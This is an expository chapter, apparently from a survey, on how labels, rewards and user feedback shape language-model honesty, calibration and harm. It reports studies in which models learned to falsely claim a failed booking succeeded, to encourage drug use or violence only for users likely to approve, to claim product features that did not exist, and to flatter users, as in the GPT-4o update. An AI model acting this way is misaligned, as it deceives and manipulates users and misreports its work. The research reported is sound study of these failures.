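A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper lists 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) The right threshold depends on the use. A tenant about to go to court needs a higher one than someone settling a bet.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that one model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it is not. They tested this in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, published in *Nature*), by putting 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four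 scored below zero, so a model that always abstained would have scored higher.

The same experiment shows how grading can discourage a useful fix. Each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so the more careful system would have scored lower on an ordinary leaderboard. When the penalties were stated, it scored higher than the original. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the same grading would create the same incentive for any model.

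### Training models to abstain

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a training reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer. By the formula above, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds 50%.

They trained with GRPO. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a question, gives six false answers and abstains twice. A reward that treats abstentions as failures gives all eight attempts the same score, so the policy learns nothing. With the three-valued reward, the average is −0.75 and each abstention has an advantage of 1.73, so the policy becomes more likely to abstain. In general, training makes abstention more likely when false answers outnumber correct ones in the group, and less likely in the opposite case.

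The table gives average results on four sets of factual questions for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could read retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Imitation, with "I don't know" as the answer to questions the model cannot solve | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
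| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

For the imitation method, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and made "I don't know" the target answer if none was correct. On CRAG, one of the four question sets, the three-valued reward reduced false answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%.

Compared with rewarding only correct answers, the three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 7.8 points and false answers by 28.9 points. This is a net benefit if the harm of a false answer is more than about 0.27 times the benefit of a correct one, as it surely is for legal or medical advice. Developers can adjust this balance by changing the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested different values and found that moderate ones greatly reduced wrong answers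 without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Abstention rewards also depend on a good answer key. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a correct answer can fail an exact-match test because the key omits a valid alternative name. If the reward penalizes wrong answers, that failure would teach the policy to abstain on a question it can answer.

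Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, built labels for cases where the documents given to a model may not contain the answer. They paired each of 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria with six sets of passages. Three sets contained the passage that answers the question among nine distractors, and three contained only distractors. Four models wrote 2,400 answers in total, and a fifth model marked whether each answer attempted the question or abstained. For each attempt, it also marked whether the passages supported the answer, whether the answer was correct, and whether it included the essential conditions and exceptions.

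Fixed rules turned these marks into 1,220 preference pairs. The rules rank an abstention above any attempted answer if the passage containing the answer is missing. Otherwise, they rank an attempt above an abstention and compare attempts by support, then correctness, then completeness. The pairs look like ordinary preference data, but each includes a recorded reason for the preference.

Training on these pairs at first raised the rate at which a version of the 8-billion-parameter Ministral model picked the better legal answer only from 59.3% to 61.9%. Abstentions tend to be much shorter than the answers they beat, so a model can learn to prefer short answers instead of learning the intended reason for the preference. When Franzone and colleagues rewrote abstentions and rejected answers to similar lengths and added general-purpose pairs, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Training on the same mixture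 without the rewriting gave only 66.0%.

The skill partly carried over to American housing law. On yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, the untrained model chose "yes" almost every time, so it was right on only 0.3% of the questions whose answer was "no". Training raised that figure to 74.2%, but accuracy on the "yes" questions fell from 100% to 60.7%. These tests show only that the models became better judges of legal answers. Nobody used the models to train an assistant, and AI judges made the labels, which no lawyers confirmed.

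Every fixed reward teaches a fixed confidence threshold for answering. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a single model for all thresholds by putting a random *t* in each prompt and penalizing errors by *t*/(1−*t*). But the model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even when there was no penalty for errors. They had more success when the model stated its confidence and the user set the threshold.

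### Scoring stated confidence

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. To train for this, a developer needs a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score when the stated probability equals the true one.

The Brier score is the standard example. If *q* is the stated confidence and *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is (*a* − *q*)². When the true chance of being right is *p*, the average loss is

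$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The model controls only *q*, and the last term is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The simple distance between *a* and *q* is not a proper scoring rule. The table compares the two scores for an answer whose true chance of being correct is 0.7.

| Stated confidence | Average Brier loss | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
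| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier score favours stating 0.7. The distance favours claiming certainty.

Wu and colleagues show that the Brier score also follows from the abstention penalty. Giving 1 for a correct answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for an error creates the same incentives as the penalty *t*/(1−*t*). Suppose users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each user accepts the answer only if the stated confidence *q* reaches their threshold. The average score is then

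$$\int_0^q a\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt = aq + \frac{1-q^2}{2}$$

Doubling this and subtracting 1 changes no incentive and gives

$$2aq - q^2 = a - (a-q)^2$$

which is a point for correctness minus the Brier loss. A model that maximises it serves cautious and adventurous users at once.

Under the Brier loss alone, a model can avoid any loss by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence, while an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, stated with 70% confidence, loses 0.21 on average. Adding the point for correctness removes this incentive. A calibrated answer with probability *p* of being correct then scores *p* − *p*(1−*p*) = *p*² on average, so answers that are more likely to be correct score higher.

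Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested these incentives on small models in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. With the Brier loss alone, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. Doubling the weight of the Brier loss gives a deliberately wrong answer the higher expected reward whenever *p* is below one half. On one reading-comprehension dataset, the model gave up selectively, with accuracy falling by about half on hard questions (from 21% to 10%) but only about a sixth on easy ones (from 63% to 53%). Equal weights on correctness and the Brier loss kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training.

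The logarithmic loss, another proper scoring rule, is −log *q* for a correct answer and −log(1−*q*) for a wrong one. It has no upper limit, so one point for correctness may not outweigh it. A calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, so a model again does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0.

### What confidence training achieves

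In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced the combined reward for language models and called it reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs, after removing one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and stated its confidence as a number.

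Ordinary training on correctness reached 63.0% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.37, meaning that stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy with an error of 0.03. On six unfamiliar datasets, ordinary training raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it from 0.40 to 0.21, which was still well above its error on the subject it was trained on.

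Low calibration error alone does not make confidence useful. A model that is right 62% of the time and gives 62% confidence on every question has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to trust. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. This happened 69% of the time with RLCR and 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, with ordinary training.

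Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and then tested it on SimpleQA. Its calibration error was 0.46, down from 0.82 before training and close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45. They describe calibration as a skill that transfers between subjects, and the drop gives some support to this claim. But the model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 means that it was still far too confident.

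They also had the model attach a confidence to each step of a solution, even though the only label was whether the final answer was right. Multiplying the step confidences gives one number to score, but it can hide the weak step. For example, ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, which is suitably low for a wrong solution even though no single step looks doubtful. Scoring only the lowest step confidence pushes the model to identify its weakest step, and this separated right steps from wrong ones better. A similar method might let an assistant flag the doubtful sentence in a page of legal advice.

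Later work has found practical weaknesses in the combined reward. Correct and wrong answers both earn zero when stated with 0% confidence, which *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) suggests can make learning unstable. It proposes either giving the Brier term a weight of one-third or guaranteeing a gap between the lowest reward for a correct answer and the highest for a wrong one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the confidence values it produces during training, so one that nearly always writes 90% gets little feedback on any other number. *RL-ARC* (2026) scores confidence expressed during the reasoning as well as the number attached to the final answer.

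### Forecasts as labels

Most factual questions need someone to supply the answer key, but later events settle a forecast, and no textbook contains the answer when the forecast is made. Waiting for those events would make training very slow, so developers can instead ask a model to forecast events that have already happened but came after its training text ends.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned old news into training data in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. One model read 248,321 articles and wrote up to three questions about each, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. Each question came with background, rules for settling it and a short answer from the article. A second model discarded questions the article did not clearly settle, kept the best one per article and rewrote text that gave away the answer. This left 52,183 of about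 745,000 questions.

The main danger is leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, despite instructions not to include it. When Chandak and colleagues trained on unfiltered questions, the model became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Background articles can also leak later information, so Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly archives instead of a live search engine and excluded everything from the month before the outcome.

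Subtler leaks are hard to remove. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) audited 1,024 background summaries for questions from a betting market and found that eight contained the market's price at the time of the forecast or a figure close to it. A model can copy the market's forecast from such a summary, even though the summary does not reveal the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a bias in the choice of questions. Newspapers report when schools close but rarely when they stay open, so a forecaster who knows that a yes-or-no question came from the news should lean towards "yes". Asking "who" or "which" reduces the problem, but the question about Ukraine still reveals that a new prime minister was likely.

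Under the combined reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, so training does little to encourage such guesses. Chandak and colleagues found that their model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. They added a second point for correctness, which raised the expected reward for that guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model had a better combined score for accuracy and calibration than a 120-billion-parameter open model on 302 later questions. Its calibration also improved on ordinary tests of facts and reasoning.

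More recent work also trains models to search for evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket. The model could search the web during training, with filters to block anything published after each question's cutoff. Calibration improved by 30 to 40%, and the average number of searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25. The trained model's Brier loss was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a tie on 265 questions, and it ran at about 5% of the cost. Opus 4.5 is no longer a leading model, but matching it at that cost is still a good result for a small model trained on so few questions.

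A single outcome is a noisy label for a forecast. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the event does not happen, the forecast may still have been right. It takes roughly 85 forecasts made at 70% to distinguish a forecaster whose events happen 70% of the time from one whose events happen 60% of the time, and more if the events are related. *AlphaBet* (2026) collects 3,965 forecasts from 1,028 events by asking about the same event on different dates. This gives a model practice in updating its forecasts, but there are still at most 1,028 independent outcomes.

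### Contested, misleading and insincere statements

Claim-by-claim checks assume that the evidence settles each claim. Evidence may settle whether the notice period in one jurisdiction is two months, but it can't settle whether that period is too short, and marking the second claim true or false enforces somebody's opinion. A checker can still test an attributed version, such as whether a tenants' association has called the period too short. When experts dispute a factual claim, the mark depends on which documents the search happened to find.

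The documents may also be wrong or out of date, so an answer can follow the passages faithfully and still reach the wrong legal conclusion. Franzone and colleagues therefore label support and correctness separately. A developer who rewards support alone trains the policy to repeat its sources, including their mistakes.

An answer can also mislead without containing a false claim. Suppose the landlord's letter gives the correct date, arrears and court address, so that every claim passes, but leaves out the tenant's right to contest the notice. A coverage score detects the omission only if the checklist includes that right, and a checklist written with the landlord in mind might not. Somebody has to decide what the reader needs to know, because evidence for the individual claims can't settle that.

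Truth also differs from sincerity, which is whether a statement matches what the speaker believes. A model can be sincerely mistaken, or can say something true that contradicts its own reasoning. Every label described so far compares the model's words with an answer key, a document or an event, so none of them measures sincerity.

The difference between a true answer and one that matches the answer key matters most when the key is wrong. Suppose the key gives a notice period as two months, but the model has good evidence that the law changed it to three. If the model can predict the key, it scores highest by answering "two months" with high confidence. Training on such items therefore teaches a model to give the answers its graders believe. A proper scoring rule does not prevent this, because it rewards an accurate estimate of the chance that the checker will accept the answer, which matches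 the chance that the answer is true only if the checker is right.

Testing a model's sincerity requires evidence about the model itself, such as whether it gives the same answer when it expects no grading, or whether its internal activity points to a different one. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that internal activity contains information about how uncertain a model is and whether its statements are accurate. That information could help detect when a model makes a claim despite internal signs that the claim may be false. But a signal that predicts accuracy doesn't necessarily show what the model believes, and a developer who calibrates the signal against the same faulty answer key will reproduce the key's mistakes.

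## Feedback from use and from later results

Once an assistant is in use, its users judge its answers without being hired to. They click a thumbs-up, fix a sentence in a draft, ask the same question again or stop using the product. Their tasks and stakes are real, which an annotator's usually are not. But they act for their own purposes, so the developer has to work out what each action means.

### How use becomes labels

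| What the user does | How it becomes a label | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks a thumb or a heart | Marks the answer good or bad | Few people click, and mostly in certain moods |
| Edits a draft | Ranks the edited version above the original | People edit only drafts worth keeping |
| Repeats or rewords a question | Marks the first answer bad | The first question may have been unclear |
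| Complains or corrects | Marks the answer bad, or guides a rewrite | Users complain only about faults they notice |
| Keeps using the product | Gives credit to earlier answers | Habit also brings people back |
| Succeeds or fails at the task | Marks the answer by its result | People who give up rarely report it |

Users rarely see two answers to the same prompt, so most of these labels concern a single answer. A developer can train on them directly with KTO, which needs only good and bad marks, or train a reward model to predict the chance of a click. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a reward model loses without the second answer. They kept one answer from each pair in a public set of comparisons and marked it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at ranking unseen pairs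 than one trained on the full comparisons. Real users also choose when to click, which is a larger problem than the missing second answer.

### Who clicks, and when

Han and colleagues used heart reactions to Meta's chatbot as training data. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so the reaction to a message carries at most 0.011 bits of information, about a thirtieth of the 0.36 bits estimated earlier for a noisy comparison. A message without a heart may have annoyed the user, or the user may have liked it and moved on. Both cases count as negative in the training data.

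Hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often at the end of a conversation. A model that predicts hearts therefore learns the share of users who like an answer multiplied by the share of those users who click. Suppose 60% of users like a warm goodbye and 0.5% of them click, while 90% like a correct tax answer and 0.05% of them click. The goodbye would get almost seven times as many hearts per user.

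Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10%. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with different weights on predicted hearts and fixed weights on helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

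| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness.

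They chose hearts partly because people who gave more on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This is a correlation, and people also return to products that don't benefit them.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

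The company's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial separately but together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It believes the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The account includes no test of the thumbs reward on its own, so it is uncertain how much of the flattery came from that reward.

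Tests before release had looked good. A small group of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial could have the same bias as the training reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the new version based on the users' reactions.

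Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In the later account, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planning an optional trial phase for volunteers. It also committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good.

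### Learning whom to manipulate

OpenAI saw the problem within days of the release. A model that misbehaved with only a few users would be harder to catch. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in simulation how training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can produce such a model.

The experiments started with a small Llama model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, and repeated rounds of KTO trained it on those ratings. In one task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. Admitting it tended to earn a bad rating, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted approval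 for them.

In a further experiment, only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. Encouraging everyone would have lost the model the approval of the other 98%, but it learned to recognise the 2% from their descriptions and encouraged only them, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible. The trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

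Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on the therapy model, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, the model stopped falsely claiming success but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Paid annotators are harder to target this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it.

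The simulated users followed instructions to reward bad answers, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence from real use, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Anthropic's Claude. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when the user's value judgments or actions had actually been distorted, but above average when the user's picture of reality had been. These are correlations, but they would make sense if people withdraw approval once they see a bad result, because someone who still believes a falsehood has not seen one.

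### Asking after the consequences

If people judge advice better once they know its result, a developer can collect their feedback then. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this hindsight feedback. Waiting for real outcomes is slow and may expose people to harm, so the paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what happens after the advice. The judge sees the simulated outcome before choosing between two conversations, and standard PPO or DPO then trains the policy on those choices.

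The main test was set in an online shop. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see a table of every product's features, but the customer could not. Buying a product that lacked the feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the highest possible score was 1.

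A 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulated the customer, the judge and the outcomes. When the judge rated conversations before seeing the outcome, PPO training raised a small chatbot's satisfaction rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average value of the customer's decision fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. When the judge saw a simulated outcome before rating, the rating was 0.41 and the value was 0.18.

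Liang and colleagues then tested similar chatbots on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios and prepared answers. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
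| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the conversation, participants rated the two chatbots nearly the same, with slightly higher ratings for the one that misled people. However, they were shopping with assigned requirements and learned the truth within minutes.

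The theory behind the method is that immediate feedback depends on what the user expects to happen, which the chatbot can influence by making false promises. A simulator that never reads the conversation can't be talked into anything, so Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate one gives the chatbot no reason to distort the facts. This is only partly right. Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution. An honest answer leads to no purchase, worth 0. A false claim leads to a purchase, and the simulator reveals the missing feature with probability *a* and otherwise shows a success worth 1. The lie then has an expected reward of

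$$(1-a) - a = 1 - 2a$$

At 90% accuracy, the expected reward for the lie is −0.8, so training discourages it, but below 50% the expected reward becomes positive. A simulator that is accurate on average can also have a consistent blind spot. If it never notices that a refrigerator is noisy, lying about the noise always earns the full reward.

The paper's formal result doesn't cover this case. It limits the error from stopping the simulation after *N* steps, which is at most

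$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and the rewards lie between *r*<sub>min</sub> and *r*<sub>max</sub>. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit falls from 3.1 after 10 steps to 0.05 after 50. The bound assumes that the steps shown are accurate. In practice, a less accurate simulator helped somewhat less: when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, the value of decisions after PPO training was 0.12 instead of 0.18.

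Feedback given in hindsight can also miss errors about the option not taken. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly put off a good product would never find out. For the same reason, such feedback would not penalize the booking model that talked users out of their trips. The judge needs to see how the alternatives would have turned out, and nobody can observe that directly with real outcomes.

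### Learning from the next message

A user's next message can give some evidence of how well the previous answer worked, without extra data collection. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user message after the first in 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. From the fifth message on, 85 of 86 contained feedback on the previous answer, mostly negative. Satisfied users may leave earlier. Praise was also a problematic signal, because in a second collection many of the prompts that led to it were attempts to get the model to break its rules, and the users were praising it for complying.

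Liu and colleagues therefore used complaints to train two small models. A stronger model was shown each complaint and rewrote the criticised answer, and the small models were trained to imitate the rewrites. Compared with training on new answers written without the complaint, this improved scores on short, simple questions in three of four cases but lowered them on longer, harder ones in all four. Scores on the harder questions may have fallen because those questions stated exactly what the user wanted, while the complaints had trained the models to guess at unstated wishes.

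In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the conclusion that user feedback is too noisy to help much. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve the answers, with or without a comment explaining the fix. The comment raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. But when the large model fixed a real user's problem only with the feedback, an AI judge preferred that revision to the one made without feedback just 34% of the time. Earlier studies that relied on automatic judges may therefore have undervalued the feedback.

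The results with planted errors are convincing, but the comments in those tests were always correct. On real conversations, a revision counted as successful if it addressed the user's comment. This measure favours revisions written with the comment in view, and human checks agreed with it only weakly (a kappa of 0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also did no training. They had first removed comments that reflected one person's wishes, such as those of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions being vegan. Only 48% of the feedback applied to everyone asking the same question. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also uses the personal feedback, by combining users' comments with their longer history, and reports gains when it measures results for each user.

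Another method needs neither a rewrite nor a separate judge. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, let the model reread its own answer *y* to a conversation *x* after seeing the user's next message *o*. Each token *yᵢ* gets the advantage

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where *y*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub> is the part of the answer before that token. Suppose a user asks for only yes or no, the model adds an explanation, and the user objects. If the first word of the explanation had a probability of 0.6 before the objection and 0.03 after it, its advantage is −3.0, and training makes it less likely. An unrelated next message changes the probabilities very little, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

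Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 14,000 WildChat conversations, selected because they contained user feedback, raised its score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following that programs can check, from 83.9% to 85.0%. Its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts rose from 14.0% to 15.5%. Training on randomly chosen conversations instead raised the IFEval score to 84.5% but lowered the mathematics and coding score to 13.4%. The gains from feedback are small, but they came from raw conversations without hired annotators. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a fair correction from an attempt to steer the model towards harm, so it would also treat praise for rule-breaking as feedback to learn from.

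### Slow effects, other people and consent

Developers cannot tell from a heart or a return visit what caused it. Han and colleagues established by random assignment that one version received more hearts, but they had to read answers and run a classifier for positive tone to learn what had changed. Slow effects are even harder to trace. If someone gradually comes to depend on an assistant, no single answer is responsible, and the user may keep clicking hearts throughout. Developers can reduce the selection problem by asking a random sample of users for a rating, and asking some of them again weeks later.

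Even a rating given months later covers only what happened to the user. If a landlord's AI-written letter gives the wrong date, the tenant may trust it and move out early without complaint. The landlord, who got the flat back sooner, would still rate the letter highly.

That tenant's name, address and arrears may also end up in the training data. WildChat's users shared their conversations in exchange for free access to a model, and Han and colleagues analysed de-identified conversations under Meta's terms of service. Neither arrangement involves consent from the people users write about. Liu and colleagues warn that training on dialogues can leak private information, and Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and governance. At a minimum, a developer should ask users before training on their conversations, remove details about other people, and let users withdraw before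 a training run starts, because it is hard to remove one conversation's influence from a finished model. A developer that asks for a rating months later also has to keep each answer linked to an identifiable person until the result is known.

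## Judgments of harm to people outside the conversation

Even an honest, well-informed rating from the landlord can't protect the tenant, because the landlord gains from the mistake in the letter. A developer who wants the model to consider the tenant needs harm labels, which are judgments of whether an answer harms anyone, whom it harms and how badly, made separately from judgments of how useful the answer is.

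### When chatbots take the user's side

When someone describes a personal conflict to a chatbot, the other party isn't there to object. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had found the poster at fault in every case. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The rate ranged from 18% for a Gemini model to 79% for a Qwen model, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

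On 3,027 general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was about 48 percentage points higher. That comparison counts only answers that explicitly took a side, and a typical model took a side in fewer than a third of its answers.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the Reddit community had blamed them, and read a reply that either backed them or disagreed. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how much a supportive reply changed ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

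| Measure | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined dispute. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a supportive one. Yet participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. Training on those ratings, which include none from the person owed the apology, would favour replies that make an apology less likely.

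These experiments measured what people intended to do and did not check what they did afterwards. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they deliberately sought ambiguous and fairly low-stakes conflicts for the live chats. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Either way, users' ratings favoured the reply that was worse for the other person.

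A test of consistency doesn't depend on a Reddit verdict being right, which matters because the verdict is only one online community's opinion. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave four models 1,000 conflicts, each told once by one party and once by the other. They required a one-word verdict on the teller each time and counted how often a model cleared both parties to the same dispute.

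| Model | Through the developers' interface | In the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Some of these double acquittals may be fair, since the models had no way to answer that nobody was at fault. The gap between the two columns is harder to dismiss. Something in the apps, perhaps their hidden instructions, changes how often the model sides with the user, so developers should measure this behaviour in the product people use. Newer models have replaced all four.

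The training data is part of the cause. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, found that preference datasets reward answers that protect the user's self-image. But the open models that Yang and colleagues tested were about as sycophantic before the preference stage as after it, so it is worth collecting harm labels on the example answers too.

### Recording harm separately from usefulness

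A harm label starts with a list of the people an answer could affect. Annotators should write this list before they rate anything, because someone who has already decided that an answer is good has little reason to look for people it could harm. For each person, they then mark the kind of harm, its severity, its likelihood and whether it is reversible. A record for the landlord's warm but inaccurate letter might look like this.

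| Person affected | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Moves out before the law requires | High | Medium | Partly, with compensation |
| Tenant | Misses the deadline to contest the notice | High | Medium | Rarely |
| Tenant's children | Change school during the year | Medium | Low | Partly |
| Landlord | Has to start again because the notice is invalid | Medium | Medium | Yes, with a new notice |

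Severity and likelihood need separate columns because a single "risk" score would not distinguish a small, certain harm from a grave, unlikely one. The last column helps a developer decide when to be strict. If a mistake is easy to correct, the developer can tolerate a few while learning how often they happen.

Usefulness gets a separate label from harm, preferably from a different annotator who sees the landlord's request but not the harm record. Otherwise, an annotator who dislikes what the letter does to the tenant may mark it as badly written, and the developer can't tell whether a low score reflects harm or poor writing.

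BeaverTails, a dataset that researchers at Peking University released in 2023, follows part of this procedure. Annotators check each question and answer against 14 kinds of harm, including theft, discrimination and invasion of privacy, and label the answer safe only if it raises none of these concerns. They also rank the answers to each question separately for usefulness and harmlessness, so an answer can rank high on one and low on the other. The related PKU-SafeRLHF dataset has 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity. These categories identify the type of harm but not who is harmed. Self-harm mostly affects the user and theft mostly affects someone else, but many categories could involve either.

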